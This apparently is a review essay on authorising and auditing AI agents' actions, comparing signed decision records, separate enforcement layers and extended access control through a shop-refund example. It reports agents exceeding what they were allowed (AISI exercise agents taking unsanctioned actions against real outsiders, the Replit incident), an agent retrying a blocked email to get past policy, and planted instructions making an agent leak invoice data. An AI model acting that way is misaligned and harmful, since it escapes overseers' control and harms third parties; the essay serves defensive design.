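The Replit agent did something it should not have done, which left an effect to investigate. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August 2026, concerns cases in which nothing happens, so there is no such effect. Its author, who gives the name Bradley B, works for the company 11 AI Blockchain Developments and draws on experience with a fail-closed authorisation system.

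According to the draft, most audit tools write an entry only when an agent acts. They can therefore show that an agent broke a prohibition, but not that a permitted action never took place. Software that records decisions can also write an entry when it refuses a request or when a grant expires unused, because a decision exists whether or not an action follows.

Suppose a customer complains that a $620 refund never arrived. The shop's software holds refunds of that size for a supervisor, and the payment log is empty.

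| What happened | Payment log | Decision records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never requested the refund | Nothing | Nothing |
| The decision point refused it | Nothing | A refusal and the rule behind it |
| It is still waiting for a supervisor | Nothing | A hold |
| A supervisor approved it, but the agent crashed and the approval expired | Nothing | A hold, an approval and an expiry |

The case of the expired approval requires more than one entry for each decision, because if the software recorded only the approval, the shop could not tell whether the agent was still about to use it. Bradley B therefore requires an entry at the start of every state that somebody may later need to reason about. Once the software has recorded a hold, the absence of further entries counts as a claim that the hold continues, but it doesn't show that the supervisor is looking at the request. The draft acknowledges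 that a party making no progress is indistinguishable from one that is working.

The draft also calls for expiry times to follow a rule stated in advance, such as a multiple of the expected duration, because nobody can judge a clock time on its own against the job it governs. It cites a measurement from a mailing list in which too short a time limit cut off roughly three-quarters of long-running work. An auditor who read those expiries as failures would mistake normal operation for repeated violations.

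If the agent never requests authorisation, the decision records will be empty, like the payment log. Bradley B states this as a limit of the model. It also applies to the Replit case, because a command that never passes through a decision point produces no decision record, however well the organisation signs its records.

The draft objects to where most organisations have placed their logging, not to logs themselves. A log can record refusals if the component that issues them writes to it.

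### Why refusals go missing

Bradley B calls the refusal path "the one nobody instruments" and describes refusals as the records people most often need and least often keep. The draft bases this on its author's experience and discussion among other implementers, not on a survey. The claim is still plausible, because logging code usually sits in the tool that does the work, and a refused call never reaches the tool. Somebody is also likely to notice if the log entry for a completed payment is missing, because the payment shows up on a bank statement, but a refused payment doesn't appear there.

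The traces that agent software produces have a similar weakness. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) finds that these traces rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as distinct phases. In one of its examples, an agent reads customer records and tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the trace contains only the database query and the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether this was an ordinary run or an attempt to get round the policy.

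The same thing could happen with refunds. If the software refuses a refund of 620 dollars and the agent then requests two of 310, the payment log shows two ordinary payments but not the refusal a minute earlier, which is the reason to look at them.

Some designs, including Uchibeke's and Munoz's, already produce signed records of refusals. Bradley B would require refusals to be kept and signed with the same protection as approvals. A refusal is good evidence that the action did not happen, but only if the software cannot act without a favourable decision. In an advisory deployment, a payment may have gone out despite the refusal, so the draft requires each record to indicate whether the component that produced it also enforces decisions.

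### Decision logs, approval tickets and detailed traces

Many organisations already keep something close to an authorisation record. The closest is the decision log of a policy engine, which is software that evaluates machine-readable policies for other programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and sets out what an agent's audit log should capture, including the tool's inputs, the chain of delegation, the outcome at the enforcement point, the matched rule and the approval status. A log with all of this, plus the policy version, contains most of what an authorisation record needs.

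The engine can evaluate only what the application sends it, so its entry may lack important details. If the shop's application asks whether the agent may refund order 1234 but omits the amount, the entry will fit a refund of any size. The entry may also identify only a shared service account. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

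The time of signing also matters, because a signature added when an auditor asks for the file covers only what the file contains by then, which may not be what the engine decided. A decision log becomes a set of authorisation records if each entry identifies the exact request and the policy version, carries a signature from the time of the decision, and is safely stored before the enforcement point releases the call. An organisation that has a policy engine may need only modest changes to produce such records.

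Approval tickets start with a person's consent. Zhao describes a constructed case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's written policy is stricter for emails with attachments. A signed-in person must first approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A separate authorisation server issues the grant.

For one email, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered the matching attachment to the named recipient four seconds later. For another, a user had clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the server held no grant. Zhao concludes that the second email contradicts the firm's claim, provided that the server's log is complete. The user may have meant to approve the email, but only the agent's own log recorded the click, and no separate component had tied it to that recipient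 and that file. Zhao cites another Internet-Draft, on agent authorisation, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". For a third email, part of the server's log was lost, so Zhao judged the case "undecidable" and did not count it against the firm's claim.

A ticket that reads "refund approved" has the same defect, and usually leaves out the amount as well. To serve as an authorisation record, it would have to identify one exact action, authenticate the approver, expire, and allow no more uses than the approver intended. An enforcement point would also have to check it before the action. The approver need not approve each item separately, since one grant in Zhao's case can list several documents for the same recipient. The original ticket is still worth keeping because it may contain the conversation that led to the approval, which few authorisation records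 have room for.

A detailed trace that also includes the policy version is the hardest case to distinguish from an authorisation record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes such a trace for an agent that investigates database failures. The trace contains the agent's plans, its steps and the reasoning behind them, and its conclusion about the cause. Separate software captures the commands and file changes, then compares them with the agent's account after the session. A file written once at the start of the session names version 3 of the access policy for the agent's role.

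For many purposes, such a trace is better than an authorisation record because it covers both the agent's stated reasons and the results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends that auditors see policy versions alongside checkpoints and overrides. With the full request, the policy and the relevant state, an auditor could apply the rules afterwards and work out whether each step complied, but only if the trace holds every field the rules refer to. Nian and colleagues point out that omitting a single field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check, however many events the trace contains. For example, an auditor cannot tell from a trace without approvals whether the agent obeyed a rule that requires them.

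Even a complete trace may not show whether an action was authorised, because an action can comply with a policy that nobody applied to it. A policy version number recorded at the start of a session doesn't show that any software checked the policy before step 3, and it may be out of date by step 30 if an administrator has changed the rules. To turn the trace into authorisation records, the software would have to stop before each consequential step, get a decision under the current policy, and sign and store that decision before continuing. It would also have to record the steps it refused, which a trace of completed work omits.

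## The case for a separate enforcement layer

An organisation that wants software to stop before each consequential step could put the stop in its existing access control system, in each tool, or in a new layer between its agents and their tools. Fatmi, Meyman and Uchibeke argue for the new layer, and Fatmi makes the argument most fully.

It starts from the pace at which businesses used to approve things. A supervisor approved a payment, and then the payment went out. An agent can form a request and trigger the payment in one computational step, so the moment for approval disappears unless somebody builds it back in. Fatmi goes through the systems that might fill the gap:

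1. Identity systems decide who may use a resource, not whether one particular use should go ahead.
2. Protocols check that a message has the right form and deliver it. They don't decide whether its contents should take effect.
3. Training and content filters make harmful requests less likely, but cannot refuse a request that the model has already made.
4. Orchestration software coordinates the plans of several agents. An agent can still retry a step or call a tool outside the plan.
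5. Logs record effects, and by then it is too late to refuse.
6. None of these decides whether this action may happen now, so something else on the path between agent and tool must.

According to Fatmi, an identity system's decision depends only on the user, the resource and the permission, so it would be the same for a refund to the customer with the broken coffee machine and a refund to a stranger's card.

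Uchibeke notes that the enterprise guide to Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents communicate with each other, requires agents to "enforce appropriate authorization before performing sensitive actions" but does not specify how. Fatmi adds that when a tool can be reached through two protocols, a rule written into one does not apply to requests that arrive through the other.

### What the necessity proof establishes

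Fatmi also makes the stronger claim that the new boundary is necessary. According to Fatmi's "necessity lemma", any system that is deterministic, replayable, fail-closed and impossible to bypass must have a canonical form for actions and a mandatory checkpoint before every outside effect.

The part about the checkpoint is nearly true by definition, since a system that checks every action must contain a check. The part about canonical form is less well supported. Fatmi holds that decisions made directly on an agent's raw requests cannot be deterministic, because agents phrase the same request in different ways. But a rule that reads the amount from a named field produces the same result wherever that field appears in the request, and Uchibeke's refund rules work this way. Canonical form matters more for matching a decision to the exact request that follows it.

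One objection is that a company could extend its identity system until it had all four properties. Fatmi anticipates this and answers that the extended system would be the same boundary "under a different name". This answer preserves the lemma but changes what it proves. If the shop adds refund amounts, daily totals and a fail-closed default to its existing access control, and routes every refund through it, Fatmi would have to count the result as a success. So the lemma shows that something has to perform the function, but not that this requires a new product. This is consistent with Fatmi's description of the boundary as architectural rather than as a service.

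The paper is also less strict about enforcement than the lemma suggests. Its shadow mode, a form of advisory deployment, evaluates and records each decision without enforcing it, and Fatmi writes that "blocking may be optional, but decision capture is not". A company that ran only in shadow mode would learn which refunds its policy would have stopped, but it would not stop any of them, which is the same fault Fatmi finds with logs.

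### Meyman's three problems

Meyman describes execution-time authorisation as a separate category, "irreducible" to guardrails, alignment, identity and access management, observability or orchestration. The list is nearly the same as Fatmi's, but Meyman starts from the complaint that vendors use "AI governance" for logging, filters, model training and dashboards alike, so a buyer cannot tell what a product does. *A Taxonomy of AI Governance Approaches* (2026) divides the field into three problems, which the table illustrates with examples from the shop.

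| Problem | Question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | What happened? | A dashboard shows 212 refunds yesterday |
| Alignment | Is the system generally safe? | In tests, the model rarely proposes a refund outside the policy |
| Authorisation | Was this specific action permitted under policy? | The 480-dollar refund complied with version 7 |

The division is useful because a good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered. A model that proposes a bad refund once in 10,000 requests is well aligned by most standards, but the shop still needs to know whether today's refund was the bad one. Meyman also includes tests meant to disqualify products. For instance, an outsider must be able to replay a verdict offline without trusting the vendor.

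The question about authorisation is worded in the past tense, though, so an auditor with a complete enough trace could answer it after the action. Stopping the action is a separate requirement, which Meyman builds into the definition, and it is the reason for putting a layer in front of the action. In another paper, Meyman calls the case for authorisation infrastructure "structural rather than empirical" and derives it from engineering constraints and the direction of regulation. Such an argument can establish what the layer must do, but not how often organisations come to harm without one.

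Meyman later narrowed the claim. Execution-time authorisation is still necessary, but it is now one of five dimensions of governance:

- **Ontology:** the terms in a rule keep a stable meaning, such as what counts as "damaged goods".
- **Codification:** somebody turns the written policy into rules that a machine can verify.
- **Decision logic:** identical state always leads to an identical outcome.
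- **Proof:** outsiders can replay a decision and verify that it was correct.
- **Execution authorisation:** software enforces the outcome at the moment of action and fails closed.

Meyman holds that strength in one dimension cannot make up for the absence of another. This concession is partly a change of definition, because the earlier account of execution-time authorisation already included deterministic decisions and replay. The real additions are ontology and codification, and they matter in practice. If the machine-readable rule differs from the written policy, as it did for the 620-dollar refund, even perfect enforcement applies the wrong policy.

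### A control category, and a cash machine

Uchibeke wants standards bodies to recognise "pre-action authorization" as a control category, meaning a group of safeguards that a standard can require and an auditor can look for. The proposal has five requirements:

1. The organisation defines a machine-readable policy stating which tool calls an agent may make, under what conditions and at what level of identity verification.
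2. A hook in the platform enforces the policy before each tool call, independently of the model's reasoning.
3. The organisation issues verifiable credentials that bind each agent to the capabilities it may use.
4. The organisation keeps a tamper-evident log of all authorisation decisions.
5. Without a valid decision, the default is to refuse the call.

Most of these requirements follow from the argument for checking actions in advance, but the requirement for credentials does not. A shop could keep every limit in a central policy, check every refund against it, and still fail the audit because its agents carried no passports. Uchibeke's own product issues passports. The log requirement is also looser than it looks, since a log can meet it without recording the policy version or being stored before the action.

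Uchibeke cites PCAS, an independently developed academic system that also runs deterministic checks before each action, as evidence that the category is real. But PCAS is a reference monitor, so the similarity supports the fifty-year-old idea of checking every access at least as well as it supports a new category. Uchibeke also maps the Open Agent Passport to five existing control families, including access control and audit, in a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. A named category might still be useful, because an auditor could then ask specifically whether an agent can act without a decision.

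Uchibeke presents authorisation before the action as one of four layers, alongside model training, a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), and evaluation of completed runs. A sandbox can't replace the authorisation check. For example, if an agent with a limit of 100 dollars per transaction tries to charge 500, the sandbox lets the charge through because it permits traffic to the payment provider, whereas a policy check refuses it. The sandbox is still needed because the policy check does nothing to contain an authorised program that turns out to be malicious.

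In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P uses a cash withdrawal to illustrate authorisation at the moment of execution. The paper was submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which had asked for comments on a report about AI in finance. In the example, someone with a Citibank card withdraws 200 dollars from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday. Before the machine pays out, separate authorities check the customer's identity, the state of the account, the relationship between the banks and compliance with regulations. The banks settle on Monday based on the record. Erik P finds no equivalent for agents in the Board's proposed practices, which operate before or after the action, and wants software to verify identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability at the moment of execution.

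The cash machine comparison works well in that neither the customer nor the machine decides whether the account can cover the withdrawal, and the banks have agreed in advance how to settle. It gives less support to the case for a new layer, because banks make these checks with their ordinary account systems. A thief with the card and the PIN can also pass them, much as an agent acting on planted instructions passes any check that its request satisfies. Erik P acknowledges that no standards body yet governs consent or liability.

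### The practical reasons

The case for separation doesn't depend on the proof. Suppose a shop lowers its refund limit from 500 to 300 dollars before a holiday sale. With a separate layer, an administrator changes one number and the new limit applies to the next request. Uchibeke points out that a rule learned in training can change only through retraining and redeployment, which a shop that rents its model usually cannot do. The shop could edit the model's written instructions just as fast, but these only influence the model and don't guarantee that it will follow the limit.

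The benefit of a separate layer grows with the number of agents. Suppose the shop has one agent in its chat window, one answering email and one in the returns department, each built by a different team. If each agent contains its own checks, three teams have to change the limit, and one of them may forget. A daily cap is even harder to enforce. Three agents that each keep their own total can refund 6,000 dollars under a cap of 2,000, so something outside them has to keep the combined total. Fatmi proposes a shared control plane, in which many agents submit actions to one authority. The disadvantage is that a mistaken rule reaches every agent at once. Copies of the decision point must also have the same current policy, or different servers could give different answers for the same refund.

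Uchibeke cites a 2026 industry survey in which 27.2 per cent of engineering teams had abandoned the authorisation features of their agent framework and written their own fixed logic. This suggests a gap in the frameworks, but it might equally mean that teams want checks fitted to their own tools, in which case they would need a reason to adopt a common layer.

A separate layer should also prevent the agent from judging itself, but simply adding a component does not achieve this. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two versions of an agent's bank transfer that have the same number of components. In one, a single party controls the agent, the policy service, the credentials, the interface to the ledger and the means of updating them. The paper counts this as an agent authorising itself, despite the policy service. The other version avoids the problem by putting the boundary under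 independent control, though the paper does not claim that this makes the system completely secure.

By that test, some of the proposed designs are doubtful. In Fatmi's simplest configuration, the agent and the component that judges it typically run in the same process or on the same machine, within one trust domain. Fatmi says this provides the same guarantees as a distributed system. That can be true only if the agent can't alter the software running beside it, and an agent that writes and runs code may well be able to. Anyone who wants independence should ask who can change the rules, replace the decision point or use the payment credential directly.

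Finally, a common layer makes one team responsible for refusals. When each tool has its own checks, the developer who wrote the tool has to deal with a refused refund, and the easiest fix is to loosen the check. A team that runs a common layer has to explain refusals to customers and colleagues, correct the rules that cause too many, and answer for the bad actions it let through. That team can also decide in advance what happens when the decision point is down. Fatmi would never let an action proceed in that case. In an earlier response to NIST, attached to the submission on cash machines, Erik P makes the response depend on the type of action. Payments are blocked. Low-impact, reversible actions may rely for a limited time on a stored decision. A robot stops its high-energy movement but keeps its sensors on, because an uncontrolled shutdown could itself be dangerous. This seems the better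 approach, though someone has to classify the actions first.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. The agents did not break out of their test environment, but they could do far more than their task required. This is the gap Fatmi describes between holding a permission and having a particular action approved. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure", as opposed to a "containment failure", in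 which an agent defeats security controls. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

The case is much weaker evidence that an authorisation layer would have prevented the actions, because nobody tested one. Its rules would have needed to let the agents fetch tools from the internet but block contact with strangers, and somebody would have had to think of that beforehand. AISI says it did not anticipate the behaviour and had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its remedies are finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions outside the task, and better test design. The network controls amount to narrower permissions, while the monitoring comes closer to an enforcement point. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, considers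 even a check on each action incomplete unless every later step can be proven to link back to what a person originally delegated.

The runs also do not show how common such behaviour is outside tests, which AISI cannot yet estimate. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

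### Who makes the argument, and what it rests on

Several of the leading proponents sell such systems or have applied for patents on them. Fatmi is affiliated with The Faramesh Labs. Uchibeke founded APort and discloses this in the paper. Meyman's company, FERZ, advertises "patent-pending governance infrastructure". According to its *Curation policy*, FERZ also curates a research collection on AI authorisation, so the papers in it may agree partly because of how they were selected. Erik P has patent applications that extend to accountability for autonomous systems. Not every advocate has a visible product. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, argues that computing an output does not authorise it to take effect. It would place the check at the technical point of no return, such as when a database commits a change.

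These interests are a reason to examine most closely the claim that existing systems cannot do the job, because a company selling a separate layer needs that claim to be true more than its customers do. They don't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check its steps. Uchibeke's specification is also open, so another organisation could build the layer without buying it from APort.

Most of the premises are hard to dispute. A log cannot stop the payment it records, and training cannot guarantee what a model will request next. The argument depends most on the premise about identity systems, because access control already runs before the action and can refuse it. If access control can consider only the user, the resource and a standing permission, organisations need something new. Fatmi supports this premise mainly by defining identity systems that way, and gives no measurements for the claim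 that they typically fail open when a policy service is unavailable. Defenders of existing access control reply that modern systems already weigh the details of each request. If they are right, the argument supports only putting that check on every route an agent can take, and refusing the action when the check gives no answer.

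## The case for extending existing access control and audit

Fatmi's premise, that an identity system checks only the user, the resource and the permission, fairly describes role-based access control. An administrator gives a role such as "refund clerk" a list of operations, and anyone with the role may carry them out, whatever the amount. Attribute-based access control, by contrast, allows rules that refer to any known fact about the requester, the operation, the resource and the circumstances, including the amount of a refund. XACML, the OASIS policy language, has supported such rules since 2003.

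### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation policies. The shop's rule for damaged goods could look like this in Cedar, with invented names:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount <= 500 &&
  context.currency == "USD" &&
  context.reason == "damaged_goods" &&
  context.card == resource.paidWith
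};
```

The part in round brackets covers who may do what to which kind of thing, and a role-based system would stop there. The conditions after "when" concern this particular refund. The coffee-machine refund passes, while a refund of 4,800 dollars fails on the amount. A refund to a stranger's card fails on the last condition, which compares the receiving card with the card that paid for the order. This was the case that Fatmi's identity system could not tell apart from a proper refund. Cedar also refuses any request that no rule permits, so a missing rule blocks the refund, as it does in Uchibeke's design. (The rule assumes whole dollars. For cents, Cedar has a separate decimal type with its own comparison function.)

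The card condition works only if the order's details come from the shop's database. If the agent supplied both card numbers, planted instructions could make them match.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells something close to this. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes an example that lets one named user process refunds of up to 500 dollars. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway intercepts the agent traffic that goes through it and checks each request against the policies before allowing access to the tool. That gives the shop a decision point and an enforcement point, both built from ordinary access control.

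Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so it has no direct way to hold a 620-dollar refund for a supervisor's approval. The shop could add a rule that permits larger refunds once the request carries a supervisor's approval, but its application would need a way to identify which denied requests would be allowed with that approval. Open Policy Agent, another open-source policy engine, can return structured answers, so its policies can return "hold".

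A daily cap needs a running total, which Cedar does not keep. An application can normally pass the total in as a fact, but in AgentCore the only context an ordinary policy can use is AWS's record of the tool's input. AWS has since added temporal policies, which depend on earlier calls. In its example, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the past hour. The shop could use the same pattern to allow refunds only to a card that a recent order lookup returned.

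Fatmi and Meyman can accept all this and still reply that a policy engine only returns decisions. Somebody has to make sure that the agent's software requests a decision before every action and follows it. AWS's gateway cannot stop a refund that the agent sends straight to the payment provider with a stolen key. The engine's log may also fall short of an authorisation record. An entry in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* has most of what such a record needs: an identifier for the decision, the policy revision, the input, the result and the time. But the sample entry has no signature and no link to an earlier entry, and the engine uploads decisions in compressed batches after returning them. A payment can therefore go out before its entry is safely stored, unless the shop adds a step that stores the entry first.

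This reply is right about the remaining work, but anyone who argues this way can no longer claim that access control cannot judge individual actions. A company can do that work by adding a gateway that nobody can bypass and a better log to the engine it already has.

### Agents as ordinary workloads

Several engineers have tried to show that existing internet standards already supply most of what agent authorisation needs. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) complain that many agent projects reinvent existing mechanisms in isolation. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity, and apply OAuth 2.0 to it instead of proposing a new protocol. OAuth, the standard behind the screen where you allow an app to read your calendar, lets a person give software limited access without handing over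 a password.

For the shop, the arrangement would go roughly as follows:

1. The platform gives the refund agent an identifier and a short-lived credential. The language model never sees the credential, so planted text cannot trick the model into revealing it.
2. The agent asks an authorisation server for an access token. The server applies its policy and may first ask a person to approve.
3. The server issues a token that names the agent and, where the agent acts for someone else, that person or system too.
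4. The payment service checks the token, along with any role-based, attribute-based or other policy rules it has, and then accepts or rejects the request.
5. If the payment service consists of several smaller programs, it can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which holds details such as the amount.

A thief who finds a transaction token for a 480-dollar refund in a log file cannot use it for a refund of 4,800. A Permit is similarly tied to the digest of one request. But if planted instructions have already led the agent to request 4,800 dollars, the payment service will obtain a valid transaction token for that amount. Only the rules in steps 2 and 4 can catch that request, and Kasselman and colleagues leave the format and content of those rules to each organisation. They also leave open how a task described in ordinary language becomes a list of the access it requires.

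Kasselman and colleagues are strict about human approval. Their draft is the source of the rule Zhao applied to the law firm's emails, that a click in the agent's own window is not an authorisation. The authorisation server has to turn the click into a grant, for example by sending a request to the person's phone. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the protocol they suggest for this may need more work when the confirmation comes in the middle of a task, which is when a refund agent would usually need confirmation.

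They also require tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions. They call for versioned policies elsewhere, but their minimum list of fields leaves out the policy version. A shop could therefore record every required field and still be unable to find the refunds it issued under version 7 of its policy.

*The Agent Access Model*, a paper by Silverlock on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, is probably the best test of the standards route, because it also starts from existing access control. It builds on BeyondCorp, Google's system for judging each request by the user's identity and device instead of the network it comes from, and adds the agent's task as a further input. A task might allow an agent to read three tables for ten minutes, with everything else refused by default.

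Silverlock then identifies gaps in the standards. One OAuth extension, DPoP, makes the sender prove possession of a key with each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The proof covers the request's type and web address but not its contents. At an address that accepts refunds, the same proof would be valid for a refund of $480 or $4,800. Silverlock therefore wants the software around the model to finalise the complete request, have the access engine evaluate it, and send exactly that request. The Model Context Protocol likewise has no rules of its own for individual tools or their inputs. Silverlock's final design has six components, including a log that the enforcement points write, not the model.

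Fatmi could fairly call this the new layer, but Silverlock could just as fairly reply that security teams know how to run all of its parts: an access engine, short-lived credentials, a gateway and a log.

### Auditing a chain of agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz take the same approach to audit, and they give an example that a single company's enforcement layer would find hard to handle. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company may have followed its own rules. To find out where the request went wrong, someone has to connect what the user asked for, what each agent passed on, what each was allowed to do and what happened.

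In the September 2026 version of their architecture, Kühlewind and Birkholz build this from existing parts. OAuth covers the handing over of authority, and SCITT provides public proof that a record existed at a certain time. A further framework, RATS, supplies evidence about which software was running. The participants then write four types of record:

| Record | What it covers | Possible example at the shop |
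|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | The customer's complaint about the coffee machine |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives to another, and its limits | The chat agent lets a payments agent issue refunds until 10:30 |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do, such as a grant, an approval, a revocation or an expiry | A supervisor raises the agent's limit to 700 dollars for one hour |
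| Action | An operation, at the boundary where it took effect | The payment provider receives the request for 480 dollars |

All four carry a shared identifier for the whole job, and each points to the event that led to it. An auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment by reading the transition records in order. In their overview, Kühlewind and Birkholz have the agent write the action record. Elsewhere they say it should be written at the boundary of the tool or service and reflect the request as the service received it. This is much better evidence because the agent is the party under suspicion.

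Their sample records, offered only as illustrations, happen to show both the use and the limit of this kind of audit. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 under a right to write to the calendar. In another, from the same job, the user first grants that right at 10:02. This is surely a slip in the examples, but an auditor with real records like these would see that the agent had acted two minutes before it had permission, though only after the event was already in the calendar.

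Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their auditing as "inherently post-hoc" and leave real-time enforcement out of scope, although they expect tools and services to check an agent's authority in the usual way. They also exclude the case of a hostile service that deliberately fails to record its actions.

Fatmi's objection that a log cannot refuse a payment doesn't apply to a design that leaves refusal to access control. A more serious problem is that none of the four types records a single decision about a single request. Suppose the decision point refuses a 620-dollar refund. There is no transition to record because the agent's authority has not changed, and there is no action record because no operation took effect. A supervisor's refusal would count as an interaction, but a refusal by software doesn't seem to fit naturally into any of the types. Bradley B says these are the refusals that organisations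 most often fail to keep. The shop could add a fifth type, or keep its own authorisation records and attach the shared identifier to them.

### What became of the AUDIT proposal

In May 2026 the two authors asked the IETF for a meeting to discuss a new working group called AUDIT. The IETF often uses such meetings, known as "birds of a feather" sessions, to test interest in a new group, and they expected about 100 people to attend. Their request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), is good evidence that they thought little was missing. It lists one item under entirely new protocols or practices, a data model for records, and the rest of the work would adapt or extend existing standards.

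In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Birkholz (2026) sent related groups a proposed charter that ruled out defining audit policies or compliance frameworks. Thomas Fossati, a participant in the discussion, had noticed considerable overlap with at least four existing groups and called it "both good and bad". Another reader, Sweeney (2026), asked for guidance on chains in which some services use cookies or simple keys instead of OAuth.

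The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. The entry in Kühlewind's document history gives no reason, so it doesn't show whether the overlap was decisive. According to the IETF's *BOF Requests*, the IETF had accepted other meetings about agents for the same summer. One was on collaboration among several agents, a subject on which it had declined an earlier request, so a refusal is not necessarily final. Kühlewind and Birkholz published their revised architecture two months after the July decision, but as individuals, without the backing of a working group.

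The identity work has made more progress. The working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and by September a working-group document had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved a standard. In their slides for a July session on how agents communicate, the organisers left authorisation to the IETF's OAuth group and agent identity to WIMSE. So for now, at least at the IETF, agents are a matter for the existing identity groups.

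### Who writes the rules

Neither a policy engine nor a new layer can check whether a rule matches what the shop meant to write. In AWS's refund example, the text limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500, so a customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing. The authorisation record for that refusal would still be signed and complete, and anyone who replayed the decision would get the same result.

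Windley (2026), in *From Architecture to Accountability*, states this problem in general terms: "intent lives with people, but execution happens in systems". Windley argues that governance connects the two. Writing, analysing, reviewing and enforcing policies are all necessary, but without governance they remain isolated activities. Even well-designed decision and enforcement points can drift from what people intended as exceptions accumulate and new uses appear.

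Windley measures drift by effective access, meaning who can actually do what once all the rules apply together. For example, a harmless-sounding rule that lets managers see documents belonging to the people who report to them may turn out to be much broader than anyone expected when its effects are listed for every manager and every document. A team needs something to compare that list with, so Windley recommends writing down each access decision with its reasons and trade-offs. Tests, audit results and review history then show whether the system still matches the written decision.

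This account can be used to argue against a separate enforcement layer. Suppose a platform team runs the layer and the refunds department owns the refund policy. When the customer with the 500-dollar claim complains, the platform team can say it applied the rule correctly, and the refunds department can say its policy allowed the refund. The platform team can stop refunds without being responsible for the policy, and the refunds department cannot see or change what stops them. Calling the layer "governance" may make this worse, because the company may believe it has bought all of governance when it has bought only enforcement.

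The proponents can fairly reply that separate software does not need a separate owner. The refunds department could write and test the rule, while the platform team made sure that every refund met it. Windley, who argues throughout that authorisation must be deterministic and stay outside the language model, would presumably not object. It also helps to have some separation between the people involved, since a department that could switch off its own checks would be tempted to do so when it was busy. Meyman, too, now counts translating written policy into rules as a separate dimension of governance.

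The reply leaves out a link from the record to the people responsible for the policy. An authorisation record may show that version 7 of the policy applied, but not who approved it or what they wanted it to achieve. If each policy version pointed to a note of the kind Windley recommends, the auditor could trace a refused refund to the person who should fix the rule.

### What the two sides actually disagree about

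Suppose the shop puts its Cedar rule behind a gateway that every refund must pass, refuses refunds whenever the gateway is down, and signs and stores each decision before any money moves. Fatmi would recognise this as the new boundary, while Silverlock could call it an extension of the access engine. Either way, the same customers would get their money and the auditor would receive the same file, so the disagreement here is about the name. The name may still matter to an auditor, as Uchibeke's proposal for a named control assumes, because a company might satisfy a requirement labelled "access control" by showing only a list of roles.

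Where the check sits is an architectural choice that affects which refunds go out. A check at the payment provider covers every route to the money, but the provider doesn't know whether the customer returned the broken grinder. A gateway beside the agent can look that up, but it misses any call that bypasses it. Silverlock proposes checks both in the software around the agent and in the network, so that one can still work if the other fails. Whether software stores the decision before or after the payment is another architectural choice.

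With either design, a company can decide well or badly who may change the 500-dollar limit, who can override a refusal, and who has to answer the customer. Buying a product will not settle these questions of ownership.

The rest is largely about budgets. A company that already has a policy engine in front of its tools may need only a stricter gateway, signatures and better storage. A company whose agents share a single long-lived key, a practice Kasselman and colleagues call an "antipattern", has little to extend and will face new work on either route. There are commercial interests on both sides. Kasselman and most of the co-authors work for companies that sell identity, cloud or security products, including AWS, Okta and Ping Identity, and these companies stand to gain if customers treat agents as another kind of workload.

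## The case for judging sequences of actions

Whether the shop buys a new layer or extends its access engine, the software still checks one request at a time. Kaptein and colleagues think it should judge sequences of actions instead. The violations that worry companies most, such as leaks of customer data, often consist of several steps, each within the agent's permissions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles a company's supplier invoices. Its user wants the outside auditor to receive only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to email that file to the auditor. The email tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The email would break the user's instruction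 because of where the file's contents came from, which the request doesn't show.

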